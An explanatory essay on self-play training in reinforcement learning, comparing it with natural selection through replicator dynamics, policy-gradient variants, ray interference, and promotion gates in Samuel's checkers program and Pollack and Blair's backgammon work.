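# Selection across generations in self-play training

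## What self-play is and how far it resembles evolution

Self-play trains a system with copies or earlier versions of itself as opponents, partners or task-setters. Researchers have used it for Go, chess, poker and video games, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) credits it with strategies beyond human expertise in those games. Self-play is attractive partly because a copy is always available as an opponent, is always about as strong as the learner, and provides experience from both sides of every game.

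Self-play looks much like natural selection because winning behavior becomes more common and the next version starts from it. Much of the theory researchers apply to self-play comes from evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of populations whose members succeed or fail by playing against each other, so it matters how far the resemblance holds.

### One small game

A player needs a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Rock-paper-scissors has one situation and three actions, so the policy is three numbers, such as Rock 0.40, Paper 0.35 and Scissors 0.25. These are the starting values of a worked example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that matches the vocabulary of game theory with that of machine learning. Chess and Go have too many situations to list, so a neural network computes the probabilities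 from the position. The policy is then stored in the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers.

The player also needs a reward, which is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that change a policy to collect more reward. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, explained to Communications of the ACM that the feedback is evaluative rather than instructive. The learner gets a reward or a penalty but is never told which move it should have made.

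When the policy plays a copy of itself, Rock loses to Paper 35% of the time and beats Scissors 25% of the time, so Rock scores −0.10 per game on average. Paper scores +0.15 and Scissors −0.05. A simple learning rule multiplies each action's probability by one plus its average score. This is a discrete form of the replicator equation, under which a strategy's share grows with its advantage over the average. The new policy is Rock 0.36, Paper 0.4025, Scissors 0.2375, and it beats the old one by about one point in eighty games on average. Real training programs estimate these averages from sampled games.

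### One turn of the loop

A generation is one round of play and learning that ends in a saved model, called a checkpoint. The current policy plays many games against a frozen copy of itself, and the program records every move. The program scores the games by who won, updates the policy's weights so that actions that did better than average become more probable, and saves the result. The next generation starts from this checkpoint and also plays against it.

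Freezing the copy reduces self-play to an ordinary learning problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the other player becomes part of the environment, so any method for a single learner will work. Garrido-Merchán adds that this treatment is exact while the opponent does not change, but false when both sides are learning at once.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) describes the loop as a single repeated step, in which an "oracle" (any procedure that returns an improved agent) takes the current agent and the goal of beating it, and returns the next agent. The goal changes at each step. Zhang and colleagues give a more general version that stores a population of policies. The program draws opponents from the population, trains a new policy against them, adds it to the population, evaluates every policy and recomputes the odds of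 drawing each opponent. The simple loop is the case where the program always draws the latest policy.

### Where variation, inheritance and success sit

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential success), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited formulation. Darwin's process is a cycle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* points out, and it can explain adaptation only because it repeats.

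In self-play, variation arises during play, because a policy that spreads its probability across several actions will try different ones. Differential success is measured by the score, which the update uses to make some actions more probable and others less. Inheritance happens through the checkpoint, which carries the updated policy into the next round of play.

Lewontin's principles of natural selection are general enough that they could apply to a file of numbers. They don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so it could be Mendelian, cytoplasmic or cultural. They also don't require scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if they divide at different rates.

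The principles do require variation, which a policy can lose. If the policy always plays Rock, Paper would win every game against it, but Paper's probability is zero and the multiplying rule cannot raise it.

### Selection between actions and selection between models

There are two different things in this loop that could count as the individuals.

One candidate for the unit of selection is the action. Garrido-Merchán's glossary equates the share of a type in a population with the probability of an action in a policy, and the fitness of the type with the value of the action against current opponents. The essay *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* explains that the arithmetic still works because a mix of 40% Rock can describe either a population in which 40% of members always play Rock or a population of identical members who each play Rock 40% of the time. On this reading, selection happens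 inside a single network at every update.

The other candidate is the whole saved model. Zhang and colleagues describe a meta-game in which a player's move is to choose a policy and the payoff table shows how policies perform against one another, so a model succeeds by beating other models.

Selection in biology also acts at different levels, and Lewontin collected cases where the levels conflict. In the red mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*, abnormal particles out-reproduce normal ones within the cell, but a mould that carries only abnormal ones dies. Similarly, each self-play update favours the actions that beat the current opponent, but a long run of such updates can still produce a model that loses to an old checkpoint.

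In the plain self-play loop, each new model replaces the old one whatever the results, so there is no selection between models. Selection occurs only if developers add a test that a new model can fail, or keep a store of old models and use results to decide which ones stay in use.

### Fitness depends on who else is playing

Against the updated policy, Scissors earns about +0.04 per game, up from −0.05 a generation earlier. The move itself hasn't changed, but Paper, which it beats, has become more common.

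Biologists call this frequency dependence, and Lewontin thought that it "may even be the rule" in nature. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, conclude from it that evolution is not, in general, optimization. Under frequency dependence, the fitness landscape changes as the population adapts, so a series of real improvements against current opponents need not add up to an overall improvement.

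The reason to use self-play is that the opponent also adapts, so the task keeps changing. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a solitary version of Go in which one player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best strategy is to line the edge of the board, and once the player has learned it, there is nothing left to learn. When there is an opponent who also adapts, each solution creates the next problem. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

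In self-play, a score against current opponents stops measuring skill, because the opponents change too. *MatrixWorld* (2023), which treats self-play as competitive co-evolution, cites Dawkins's observation that predators in an arms race need not catch more prey as they evolve, because the prey also evolve. *PopuLoRA* (2026) reports the same effect in language models that set each other problems. When a single network both set and solved the problems, its success rate in training climbed until it looked nearly perfect. When separate networks set and solved them, the solvers' success rate rose and fell throughout training, but they did better than the single network on outside benchmarks.

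### What winning means in a game

If the current score is a poor guide, we need another way to define a good policy, and game theory provides the terms. Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. The prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum, because both prisoners can do better at the same time. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, each prisoner serves seven years if both confess and two years if both lie. If only one confesses, that prisoner serves one year and the other serves eight.

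A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, both prisoners confessing is an equilibrium, because a prisoner who switched to lying would serve eight years instead of seven. If both lied, they would serve only two years each, but this is not an equilibrium because either could cut their sentence to one year by confessing. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to play each action a third of the time.

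Exploitability measures how far a policy is from that ideal. It is how much a best-responding opponent can win against the fixed policy, beyond the value of the game, which is what each side gets when both play perfectly (zero in rock-paper-scissors). Always playing Rock has an exploitability of 1. The 0.40/0.35/0.25 policy has an exploitability of 0.15, because the best reply is to play Paper every time, and the even mix has 0. Each of these policies averages zero against its own copy, so all three get the same self-play score.

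Whether beating each previous strategy leads to overall improvement depends on how the strategies relate to each other. Relations are transitive when A beating B and B beating C guarantee that A beats C, as in a game where each player holds a number and the higher one wins. They are cyclic when C beats A instead, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* gives a biological example from side-blotched lizards, in which orange males dominate blue ones, blue males outcompete yellow ones by cooperating, and yellow males outcompete orange ones by sneaking.

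*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* identifies transitivity as the hidden assumption of the plain self-play loop, which tests each new model only against the previous one and relies on the winner also being able to beat earlier models. This assumption is safe in some games. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything, such as chess and Go, but it can cycle in poker and other games with hidden information. The proof applies to an idealized procedure, so the guarantee does not automatically extend to a finite network that learns from sampled games.

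### A population of identical individuals

There is a more exact way to put the comparison with evolution. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues describe self-play as the simplest learning dynamic for a population whose members are all alike. Because everyone has the same traits, one list of traits x stands for the whole population, and its change over time stands for evolution. Let f(w, x) be the payoff to a player with traits w against an opponent with traits x. Self-play then follows the rule

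dx/dt ∝ ∂f(w, x)/∂w, taken at w = x.

Each step takes the derivative of the agent's payoff with the opponent held fixed, then makes the small change to the agent's own traits that raises the payoff fastest. But the opponent is a copy of the agent, so it changes too once the step is complete, and the next derivative is taken against this changed opponent.

Biologists call this family of equations adaptive dynamics and derive it in more than one way. They can assume that mutations are small and rare, so that each one spreads or dies out before the next arrives and the population is nearly uniform most of the time. They can also assume that the population varies but clusters tightly around its average. Both derivations multiply the derivative by an extra matrix that describes which variation is available.

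In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) generalizes the point by writing a step of learning or selection as Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. Here f is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters θ, M rescales that slope, b collects effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise. For natural selection, M is the covariance matrix of the traits, which records how much each trait varies and how much traits vary together. As the population narrows around its average, the slopes become ordinary gradients and a single list of parameters describes the whole process.

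In the small game, the slopes for Rock, Paper and Scissors were −0.10, +0.15 and −0.05, but the probabilities moved by −0.04, +0.0525 and −0.0125. M scales each slope by how often the policy plays that action, so the probability of a rare action changes slowly and that of an action it never plays stays the same.

Frank describes the law as a notational partition of change. It shows that gradient training and selection share a form, but not that they behave alike. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues prove an exact equivalence between adaptive dynamics and the replicator equation for symmetric two-player zero-sum games, but only after translating the game into special coordinates. In a network's own weights, the path of self-play still depends on how the designer parametrized the policy.

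### Where the likeness fails

Mutation is blind, whereas a training program computes the direction in which to change the weights. This difference is the usual objection to comparing self-play with evolution, but it matters less than one might expect. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a scheme that adds a small random number to every weight of one network, keeps the change if the error falls, and keeps it with some probability if the error rises. Averaged over many runs, the network moves as it would under gradient descent, the standard method of stepping down the slope of the error, though the match is exact only in the limit of very small mutations. The equivalence fails for schemes in which whole populations of networks exchange material. It also assumes a fixed measure of error, which self-play has only while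 the opponent is frozen.

Shared weights are a deeper problem for the analogy. When orange lizards multiply, the genes of the yellow ones stay the same. But a network uses the same weights to respond to every position, so training on a small batch of positions also changes its responses to positions outside the batch, an effect that *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls churn. A move can therefore become more or less probable even if it hasn't led to a win or a loss. Treating probabilities as population shares is exact for rock-paper-scissors when three separately adjustable numbers represent the three moves, but only approximate for a network that plays Go.

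Inheritance in self-play also differs from inheritance in animals. A wolf that gets better at hunting through practice does not pass the improvement on in its genes, but in self-play the next generation receives the trained weights, so it does not have to relearn what the last one learned. This still fits Lewontin's principles of selection, which require of inheritance only that offspring resemble their parents.

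Unlike an extinct species, a discarded model can come back, because the training program can load its saved checkpoint as an opponent or as a new starting point. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues describe a variant, fictitious self-play, in which the agent moves in the direction that does best on average against all its past versions, whereas a gazelle only has to outrun cheetahs that are alive at the same time.

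## How winning makes a strategy more common

The replicator equation describes how fast a strategy spreads when more successful strategies are copied more often. According to *Why Learning Doesnt Add Up*, theoretical biologists first proposed it for populations of haploid organisms, which carry a single set of genes. Some common learning rules follow it exactly on average, and others differ from it by a single factor, which greatly affects how long a good but rare strategy takes to spread.

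### From reproduction to shares

Suppose that each individual playing strategy i makes copies of itself at a rate equal to its average payoff, f_i. The number of these individuals then grows at rate f_i. The whole population grows at the average of all such rates, weighted by how common each strategy is; call this average f̄. A share is the strategy's numbers divided by the total, so its growth rate is the first rate minus the second:

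dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄).

The factor x_i appears because only existing copies can reproduce, so a rare strategy grows from a small base. But rarity does not reduce the growth per copy, which is f_i − f̄. With two strategies, A and B, the average cancels out, and the ratio of A's share to B's grows at the rate f_A − f_B.

Under the equation, strategies that do better than average become more common, but the average itself need not improve. In the prisoner's dilemma, confessing brings a shorter sentence than lying whatever the mix of strategies, so confessors take over and the average sentence rises from two years to seven. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) proves that confessing also takes over in a population of reinforcement learners who meet random partners.

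Strategies can also spread through imitation, without reproduction. In one model, each individual in a large population looks at another at random and copies its strategy with a probability equal to the other's latest reward. Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues (2024), in *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent*, show that an infinite population of such imitators follows the replicator equation. They also show that the population changes exactly as a single learner would if it applied the average update of a rule named after the economist John G. Cross.

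### Cross's learning rule

Cross's rule updates the probabilities with which one player chooses each action. The player takes an action and gets a reward r between 0 and 1. If that action had probability p, its probability rises by αr(1 − p), where α is the step size. The probability q of each other action falls by αrq.

Action a is played with probability x_a, and each time it is played, that probability rises by αf_a(1 − x_a). When another action k is played, the probability of a falls by αf_k x_a. Weighting these changes by how often they happen gives an expected change of αx_a(f_a − f̄), which is the replicator equation multiplied by α.

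This is true of the average update at any step size, but a real run is a series of random updates that can drift from the average. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that a learning model of this kind converges to the replicator dynamics in a continuous-time limit, where steps become very small and very frequent.

Step size strongly affects whether a player learns the better action. Rewards in Cross's rule are never negative, so any action with a positive reward becomes more probable when the player takes it, even if another action would have given a larger reward. Suppose action A gives a reward of 0.6, action B gives 0.5, and the player starts with a 1% probability of choosing A. With a step size α of 0.1, each play of B cuts A's probability by 5% of its current value, and there is about an 82% chance that the player never tries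 A. With α = 0.01 the chance is about 13%, and with α = 0.001 it is about two in a billion. Ianni (2011) treats it as a basic requirement of a learning theory that players eventually learn an equilibrium action that always gives a higher reward than the alternatives, and names Cross's model as one that does not meet this requirement.

### The extra factor in policy gradient

Neural networks usually learn by a different rule. The network gives each action a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Policy gradient then changes the network's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest.

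In a game with one situation and one adjustable logit per action, the slope of expected reward with respect to a's logit is x_a(f_a − f̄). Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is the same expression as in the replicator equation, except that it now moves the logit and not the probability. A small rise in the logit of a rare action raises its probability roughly in proportion to the probability it already has. So the share enters twice, as Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show by writing out the result:

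dx_a/dt = x_a [x_a(f_a − f̄) − Σ_b x_b²(f_b − f̄)].

For two actions whose payoffs differ by Δ, the replicator equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ. Under softmax policy gradient with learning rate α, Russell and colleagues' formula gives dx/dt = 2αx²(1 − x)²Δ.

Suppose that strategy A beats strategy B by a constant margin of 0.1 and starts at a share of 1%. Under the replicator equation, the odds on A grow by a factor of e every 10 time units. To reach a share of 50%, the odds must rise from 1:99 to 1:1, which takes ln 99 / 0.1, or about 46 units. Softmax policy gradient with a learning rate of 1 takes about 541 units, nearly half of them to raise the share from 1% to 2%.

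| A's starting share | Time to reach 50%, replicator equation | Time to reach 50%, softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 66 |
| 1% | 46 | 541 |
| 0.1% | 69 | 5,064 |

A higher learning rate would shorten the waits in the last column, so how they change down the column matters more than the figure of 541 itself. Making A ten times rarer adds about 23 units to the wait under the replicator equation but multiplies it by eight or nine under softmax policy gradient.

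The reason is that under sampled policy gradient a rare strategy is seldom tried, and each trial also changes its probability little. With payoffs of 0.6 and 0.5 again, A at 1%, and a step size of 0.1, a single play of A raises its probability to about 7% under Cross's rule but only to about 1.1% under sampled policy gradient. Both learners try A equally rarely, but under Cross's rule the larger increase from each trial makes up for this.

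Natural gradient is a variant of policy gradient that measures step size by the change in action probabilities instead of the change in parameters. With one logit per action, it adds the learning rate times each action's payoff to that action's logit. The odds on A then grow at the rate f_A − f_B, as they do under the replicator equation, and the wait in the example falls back to 46 units.

### Past winners supply most of the data

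The natural gradient result assumes that the learner has access to the reward each action would have produced. In practice, a learner usually gets rewards only for the actions it takes, so a strategy that has become common by winning provides most of the evidence for the next update.

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) shows how sampling affects the two rules. With exact knowledge of the payoffs, both reach the best action, but the remaining gap shrinks exponentially fast under natural gradient and only in proportion to 1/t under softmax policy gradient. When the learner samples its own actions, softmax policy gradient still approaches the best policy, in the sense that the probability of falling short by any given amount goes to zero. Natural gradient, however, has a positive probability of settling permanently on any action,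 including the worst.

This happens because the learner corrects for sampling by dividing each observed reward by the probability of the action that earned it, which keeps the estimate right on average. If A has a probability of 1%, the payoffs are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and the learning rate is 0.1, a single play of A adds 6 to its logit and raises its probability to about 80%. But 99 times in 100 the learner plays B, which adds 0.05 to B's logit and makes B more likely to be played and reinforced again. Mei and colleagues call this a "vicious circle" between sampling and updating. Each play of B shrinks A's probability by a constant fraction, fast enough that the learner may never play A again.

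Softmax policy gradient avoids this because of the same factor that made it slow. As B approaches certainty, each further play of B raises its logit by less and less. A's share falls only about as fast as 1/t, which is slow enough that A is bound to be played again. Mei and colleagues prove that any learner with no outside information about which action is best faces the same trade-off. It can reach the best policy with certainty, but no faster than 1/t, or it can go faster and risk getting stuck.

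Their proofs cover a single situation with fixed, noiseless and strictly positive rewards. A game that scores a loss as −1 violates the assumption of positive rewards, and in such a game a losing move does become less probable. Natural gradient is the prototype for PPO, a popular training method that Mei and colleagues note has done very well on hard tasks such as in-hand manipulation by a robot. So the theorem shows that chance alone can lock in a worse strategy, but not how often this happens in practice. The result is consistent with the known sensitivity of such methods to their random starting point. As a fix, Mei and colleagues propose an ensemble, which reaches a near-optimal solution with high probability.

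### Past winners play mainly against themselves

In self-play the opponent is a copy of the policy, so a strategy that makes up 99% of the policy meets itself in about 98% of games. In a zero-sum game this hides its flaws. A counter-strategy that beats it every time but has a share of only 1% lowers its average payoff by about 0.01 per game. The counter-strategy wins almost every game, because it nearly always faces the common strategy, and it will spread if the learner tries it often enough to detect its higher payoff.

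In games that are not zero-sum, self-matching can keep an inferior strategy in place even when the learner constantly tries a better one. Garrido-Merchán uses the stag hunt, in which two players who hunt the stag together get 4 each, a player who hunts hare always gets 3, and a player who hunts the stag alone gets 1. If x is the share of stag hunters, a stag hunter gets 1 + 3x on average, which is more than 3 only when x is above two thirds. If the share starts at 60%, stag hunting dies out under the replicator equation, although a population of stag hunters would score higher than a population of hare hunters.

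Random exploration does not solve this. Garrido-Merchán also calculates what happens when the two players take turns revising their choice, usually picking the better reply but sometimes the worse. With moderate noise, they both hunt hare 85% of the time and both hunt the stag less than 12% of the time. With very little noise, they both hunt hare more than 99.99% of the time. The process selects for hunting hare because it is the safer choice against a partner who might make a mistake.

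### The next update starts from the winners' weights

Each update changes the existing policy instead of building a new one, so a strategy keeps the lead it gained under earlier conditions after those conditions change. Hennes and colleagues demonstrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The learner wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Its opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. In every round, the learner sees the reward that each action would have earned, so sampling does not affect the result.

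By the time the opponent switches, softmax policy gradient has made tails rare, and the logit for tails climbs slowly for the reason already given. Heads now loses every round, but the policy plays it so often that the payoff for heads is almost equal to the policy's average payoff, so the logit for heads hardly falls.

Hennes and colleagues measured regret, which is how much more the best single action would have earned over the whole run than the learner did. The regret of softmax policy gradient grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When they added a third action that always forfeits the round, the regret grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds. They also tested Hedge, an algorithm that plays each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of the total it would have earned so far. Hedge is the replicator equation in discrete steps, and its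 regret stayed nearly constant with or without the third action.

### When situations share weights

A real network has to act in many situations with the same weights, and progress in one can undo progress in another. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) studied the smallest case they could solve exactly. It has two situations and two actions, and a different action is correct in each situation. The policy has separate weights for each situation, plus one shared number that shifts it towards the same action in both.

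Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of acting correctly in each situation. Under policy gradient, in the limit of small steps and unlimited samples,

dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂),

and the equation for J₂ is the same with the labels exchanged. The first term is what the policy learns from the situation itself, and the second is the damage done through the shared number. If J₁ is 0.1 and J₂ is 0.3, then J₂ rises at a rate of 0.069 while J₁ falls at 0.003. The policy is getting worse in the first situation even though it earns a reward every time it acts correctly there.

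The damage fades once the policy has nearly mastered the second situation. By then J₁ may be very low, and its learning term shrinks with the square of J₁, so total performance stays flat for a long time before it rises again. Schaul and colleagues call this ray interference, after the fish that one of their diagrams resembles. With eight situations, the learning curves looked like staircases, with flat stretches that grew exponentially longer.

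Learning has flat stretches only when the situations interfere and the policy generates its own training data. If a teacher supplies the correct answers instead, the shared number causes just as much interference, but the flat stretches disappear. Learning in a situation then slows only as the policy approaches mastery, because its rate contains the factor 1 − J. When the policy samples its own actions, the factor is J(1 − J), where the extra J is the strategy's own share.

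Schaul and colleagues give facing several opponents as an example of this. A self-play network could therefore learn to beat one style of play first and meanwhile get worse against another, without the overall score revealing it. They warn that population training can have a similar problem when the member that learns fastest at the start takes over, leaving a population of "one-trick ponies".

It is unclear how common ray interference is in large systems. The equations are exact only for the toy problem, and Schaul and colleagues say that many complex training runs show no plateaus. They hypothesize that ray interference explains plateaus in Atari games. A developer who knows the separate parts of a task can test this by watching whether some parts stall while others improve, then training a separate network on each part to see if the stall goes away. Making some actions random also helps.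 In the toy problem, 10% random actions were enough to keep learning from dropping to zero where the policy performs very poorly.

### Neural Replicator Dynamics

Hennes and colleagues address slow adaptation by changing one line of the policy gradient algorithm. Their method, Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD), skips the softmax when computing the gradient and adjusts the network so that each action's logit rises by the action's advantage over the average. The logit update therefore no longer contains the action's own share. This amounts to using the natural gradient at the network's output and the ordinary gradient everywhere else, which avoids the computationally intensive matrix calculation that the natural gradient needs for a large network.

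When there is one situation and each action has its own logit, NeuRD is identical to Hedge. Hennes and colleagues extend Hedge's guarantee to two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. If both players use NeuRD, the average of their policies over the whole run approaches a Nash equilibrium, though the proof does not show that the final policies do. The proof requires a separate logit and a correct value for every action in every situation, and players who never forget what they have seen.

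Researchers compared NeuRD with softmax policy gradient on three card games (Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Goofspiel). The policies were small neural networks with 128 hidden units, and each method had 40 random starts per game. To make the task harder, the researchers reversed the sign of all rewards every 330,000 iterations without resetting the networks. They measured NashConv, which is related to exploitability and adds up how much each player could gain by switching to a best reply. NeuRD improved faster in all three games and finished closer to equilibrium. Both methods used an entropy penalty because storing an average of many networks is impractical, and NeuRD was less sensitive to the penalty's strength.

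These games are small, with at most 2,124 distinguishable situations, so NeuRD's advantage in them may not carry over to Go. The experiments also updated every action at every step, using a second network's estimates of what the untried actions would have earned. Those estimates will be poor for actions the policy has rarely tried.

Without such estimates, training can again lock in a strategy by chance. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) studies the version that learns only from the sampled action. Softmax policy gradient multiplies the update by the action's probability and the sampling correction divides by it, so the two cancel. NeuRD doesn't multiply by the probability, so the division remains and rare actions cause very large jumps. Morrill and colleagues propose NeuRD-CIX, which accepts some bias in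 exchange for steadier updates. They predict from theory that it will perform well more consistently than NeuRD and still adapt better than softmax policy gradient when conditions change.

Under NeuRD, as under the replicator equation, a strategy with no share cannot grow. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez, 2025) uses equations from evolutionary game theory that don't have this limit. In one of them, the Brown-von Neumann-Nash equation, a strategy that would beat the average gains share in proportion to its advantage, even if no one is using it. In the running example, A would reach 50% in about 10 time units, whether it started from 1% or from zero. The learner still needs an estimate of how well A does, which the paper's method computes from a memory of recent plays. An action missing from that memory is counted as having earned zero.

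### What changes in a large network

Nearly all of these results assume that training can adjust the probability of each action separately, which is impossible in a large network because the probabilities depend on shared weights. A large network also learns in finite steps, from noisy estimates of its payoffs, and against opponents that change while it learns. The replicator equation therefore cannot predict in detail how a large network will change during training.

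It can still describe a large network whose behavior divides cleanly into a few strategies. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built such a case from Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. They trained it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. Alice answers questions labeled A correctly and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the opposite. After reinforcement learning on the A questions only, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on the A questions and fell from 40% to zero on the B questions, although the questions were the same apart from the label. The training changed which strategy the model used but left its ability to answer the questions largely intact.

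Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that if two strategies tie for the highest reward while others do worse, the one that starts out more common grows faster under policy gradient, and the ratio between them keeps rising. The proof assumes a fixed set of strategies, exact gradients and a softmax over their shares. Under the replicator equation, that ratio would stay constant. If one strategy starts at 10% and the other at 1%, policy gradient raises the first one's logit ten times as fast, so a strategy can come to dominate an equally good rival because it was more common at the start.

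## Deciding what the next generation inherits

After an update, a training program can start the next generation from the new network regardless of its quality, or it can first test the new network against the old one and keep the better one. Inheriting every update needs no extra games and preserves every small gain, but it also preserves setbacks, and a weaker network then generates the games the next one learns from. The test, known as a promotion gate, adds selection between whole models. It requires extra games, and because their number is limited, it sometimes promotes a worse model or rejects a better one.

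### Samuel's Alpha and Beta

Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program for the IBM 704 that looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of board features. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes how the program learned the weights. Samuel had little success when a single learner played both sides, so he split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game.

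Alpha adjusted its weights at each turn, regardless of who won the game, by comparing the score it had saved for the previous position with the score it now got by looking further ahead. If the later score was higher, features that had counted in Alpha's favor gained weight and features that had counted against it lost weight. If the later score was lower, the program did the reverse. It used 16 features at a time and replaced the least informative ones with features from a reserve list of 22.

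If Alpha won a game, or was ahead when the program stopped it, Beta took over Alpha's scoring system. If Beta won or was ahead, Alpha got a black mark. After three black marks, the program usually set the weight of Alpha's leading feature to zero. Samuel added this drastic change because small adjustments can leave a learner stuck with a scoring system that is better than all its close neighbors but worse than some distant one. He could also restore an earlier version by hand.

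After a loss, Alpha continued from the weights its own corrections had produced and never reverted to Beta's. The gate prevented weak versions from being copied into Beta, the opponent the program used to measure progress.

In the first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Its play improved from extremely poor to better than average, but it lost five of the last seven games, and Samuel judged the learning erratic. He saw a danger that Beta might adopt Alpha's scoring system after a lucky win, or after a game in which Alpha gained an early advantage and its scoring system then degenerated. He therefore required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta changed.

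With this and three other main changes, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost four and drew six. Samuel thought the learning was much more stable, but this series cannot show how much the stricter gate contributed, because a programming error disabled the handover to Beta for part of it and an opponent that seldom improves is easier to beat.

Samuel also expected Alpha to win less often as learning went on. Once Beta has a scoring system that no small change can improve, most of Alpha's changes make the system worse, and Alpha may lose more than half its games. A falling pass rate can therefore mean that training has reached a good solution or that it is stuck at a mediocre one. Samuel's program learned to beat him in eight to ten hours of play, but *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reports that it could not outplay checkers masters even after later improvements.

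### Learning backgammon from wins alone

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a neural network to play backgammon through self-play, with no gate. The network estimated the expected outcome of a position. Temporal-difference (TD) learning adjusted each estimate towards the estimate for the next position, and the final estimate towards the actual result. The program, TD-Gammon, became one of the best backgammon players in the world after Tesauro added hand-built features and a deeper search.

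Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, asked how much the learning rule contributed to the success of Tesauro's program. They kept the self-play and most of Tesauro's network design but removed the learning rule, so the network could improve only through a promotion gate. Their program stored one champion, a network with 3,980 weights that all started at zero. In each generation, it added small random numbers to the weights to make a challenger, played the two against each other, and made the challenger the new champion if it won more than half the games.

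The networks improved rapidly, then declined to mediocre play. It can take hundreds of games to find out which of two similar backgammon players is better, so a lucky novice often replaced a better champion. Pollack and Blair named this the "Buster Douglas Effect", after a boxer who held the world heavyweight title for nine months in 1990.

Playing hundreds of games per challenger would have taken too much computing, so the program reduced the effect of luck in other ways. It played games in pairs, with the same dice rolls and the sides swapped, so that two identical networks would always win one each. When a challenger won, the champion's weights moved only 5% of the way towards the challenger's, which limited the damage if the win was due to luck. The program also required more wins as training went on. A challenger first had to win three games out of four, then five out of six after 10,000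 generations, and seven out of eight after 70,000.

Pollack and Blair measured progress by playing their champion against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. The champion won no games at first, about a third by generation 20,000, and 40% by generation 100,000. The best player they produced won about 45%.

Pollack and Blair expected a better champion to be harder to beat, but challengers succeeded more often as training went on. Small changes to a mature player's weights produce networks that make mostly the same moves, so the typical challenger is almost as good as the champion. With so few games per test, the champion could then drift, changing by chance rather than because its replacements were better. They suggest that drift may explain why performance against Pubeval faltered after generation 20,000, and they made the test stricter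 to counteract it.

Raising the bar too early also did harm. When Pollack and Blair repeated the experiment ten times with the same schedule, only one run produced a competitive player. In the other nine, the bar seemed to have risen before enough challengers were succeeding, which then cut their success rate further. Pollack and Blair changed the program to raise the bar only when more than 15% of challengers had succeeded over the last 1,000 generations. All ten runs under this rule produced competitive players, though none quite matched the original.

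### What explained TD-Gammon's success

Pollack and Blair first argued in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996) that TD-Gammon succeeded mainly because of self-play and the nature of backgammon, rather than TD learning.

Their best evidence for self-play comes from an experiment that kept the learning method the same and changed only the opponent. The champion and the challenger each played the same opponent, a third network, with the same dice. The champion's weights changed only if it lost all its games and the challenger won all of its own. In three versions, the opponent was a fixed network from generation 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 of the original run. The fourth version used a copy of the current champion and did better than the other three. Learning was slow against a fixed opponent that was much too strong or much too weak, whereas a copy kept the chance of winning near 50%. Each result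 is an average of only four runs.

Self-play can stall when challengers cannot find the champion's weaknesses, which can happen if the champion plays only a narrow range of games. In chess, for example, it could steer every game towards a draw. Pollack and Blair call such outcomes mediocre stable states, and argue that backgammon makes them less likely because it has no draws and the dice force both players into unfamiliar positions. They also found that while the two sides' pieces could still block or hit each other, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85%, so almost every move still had consequences to learn from.

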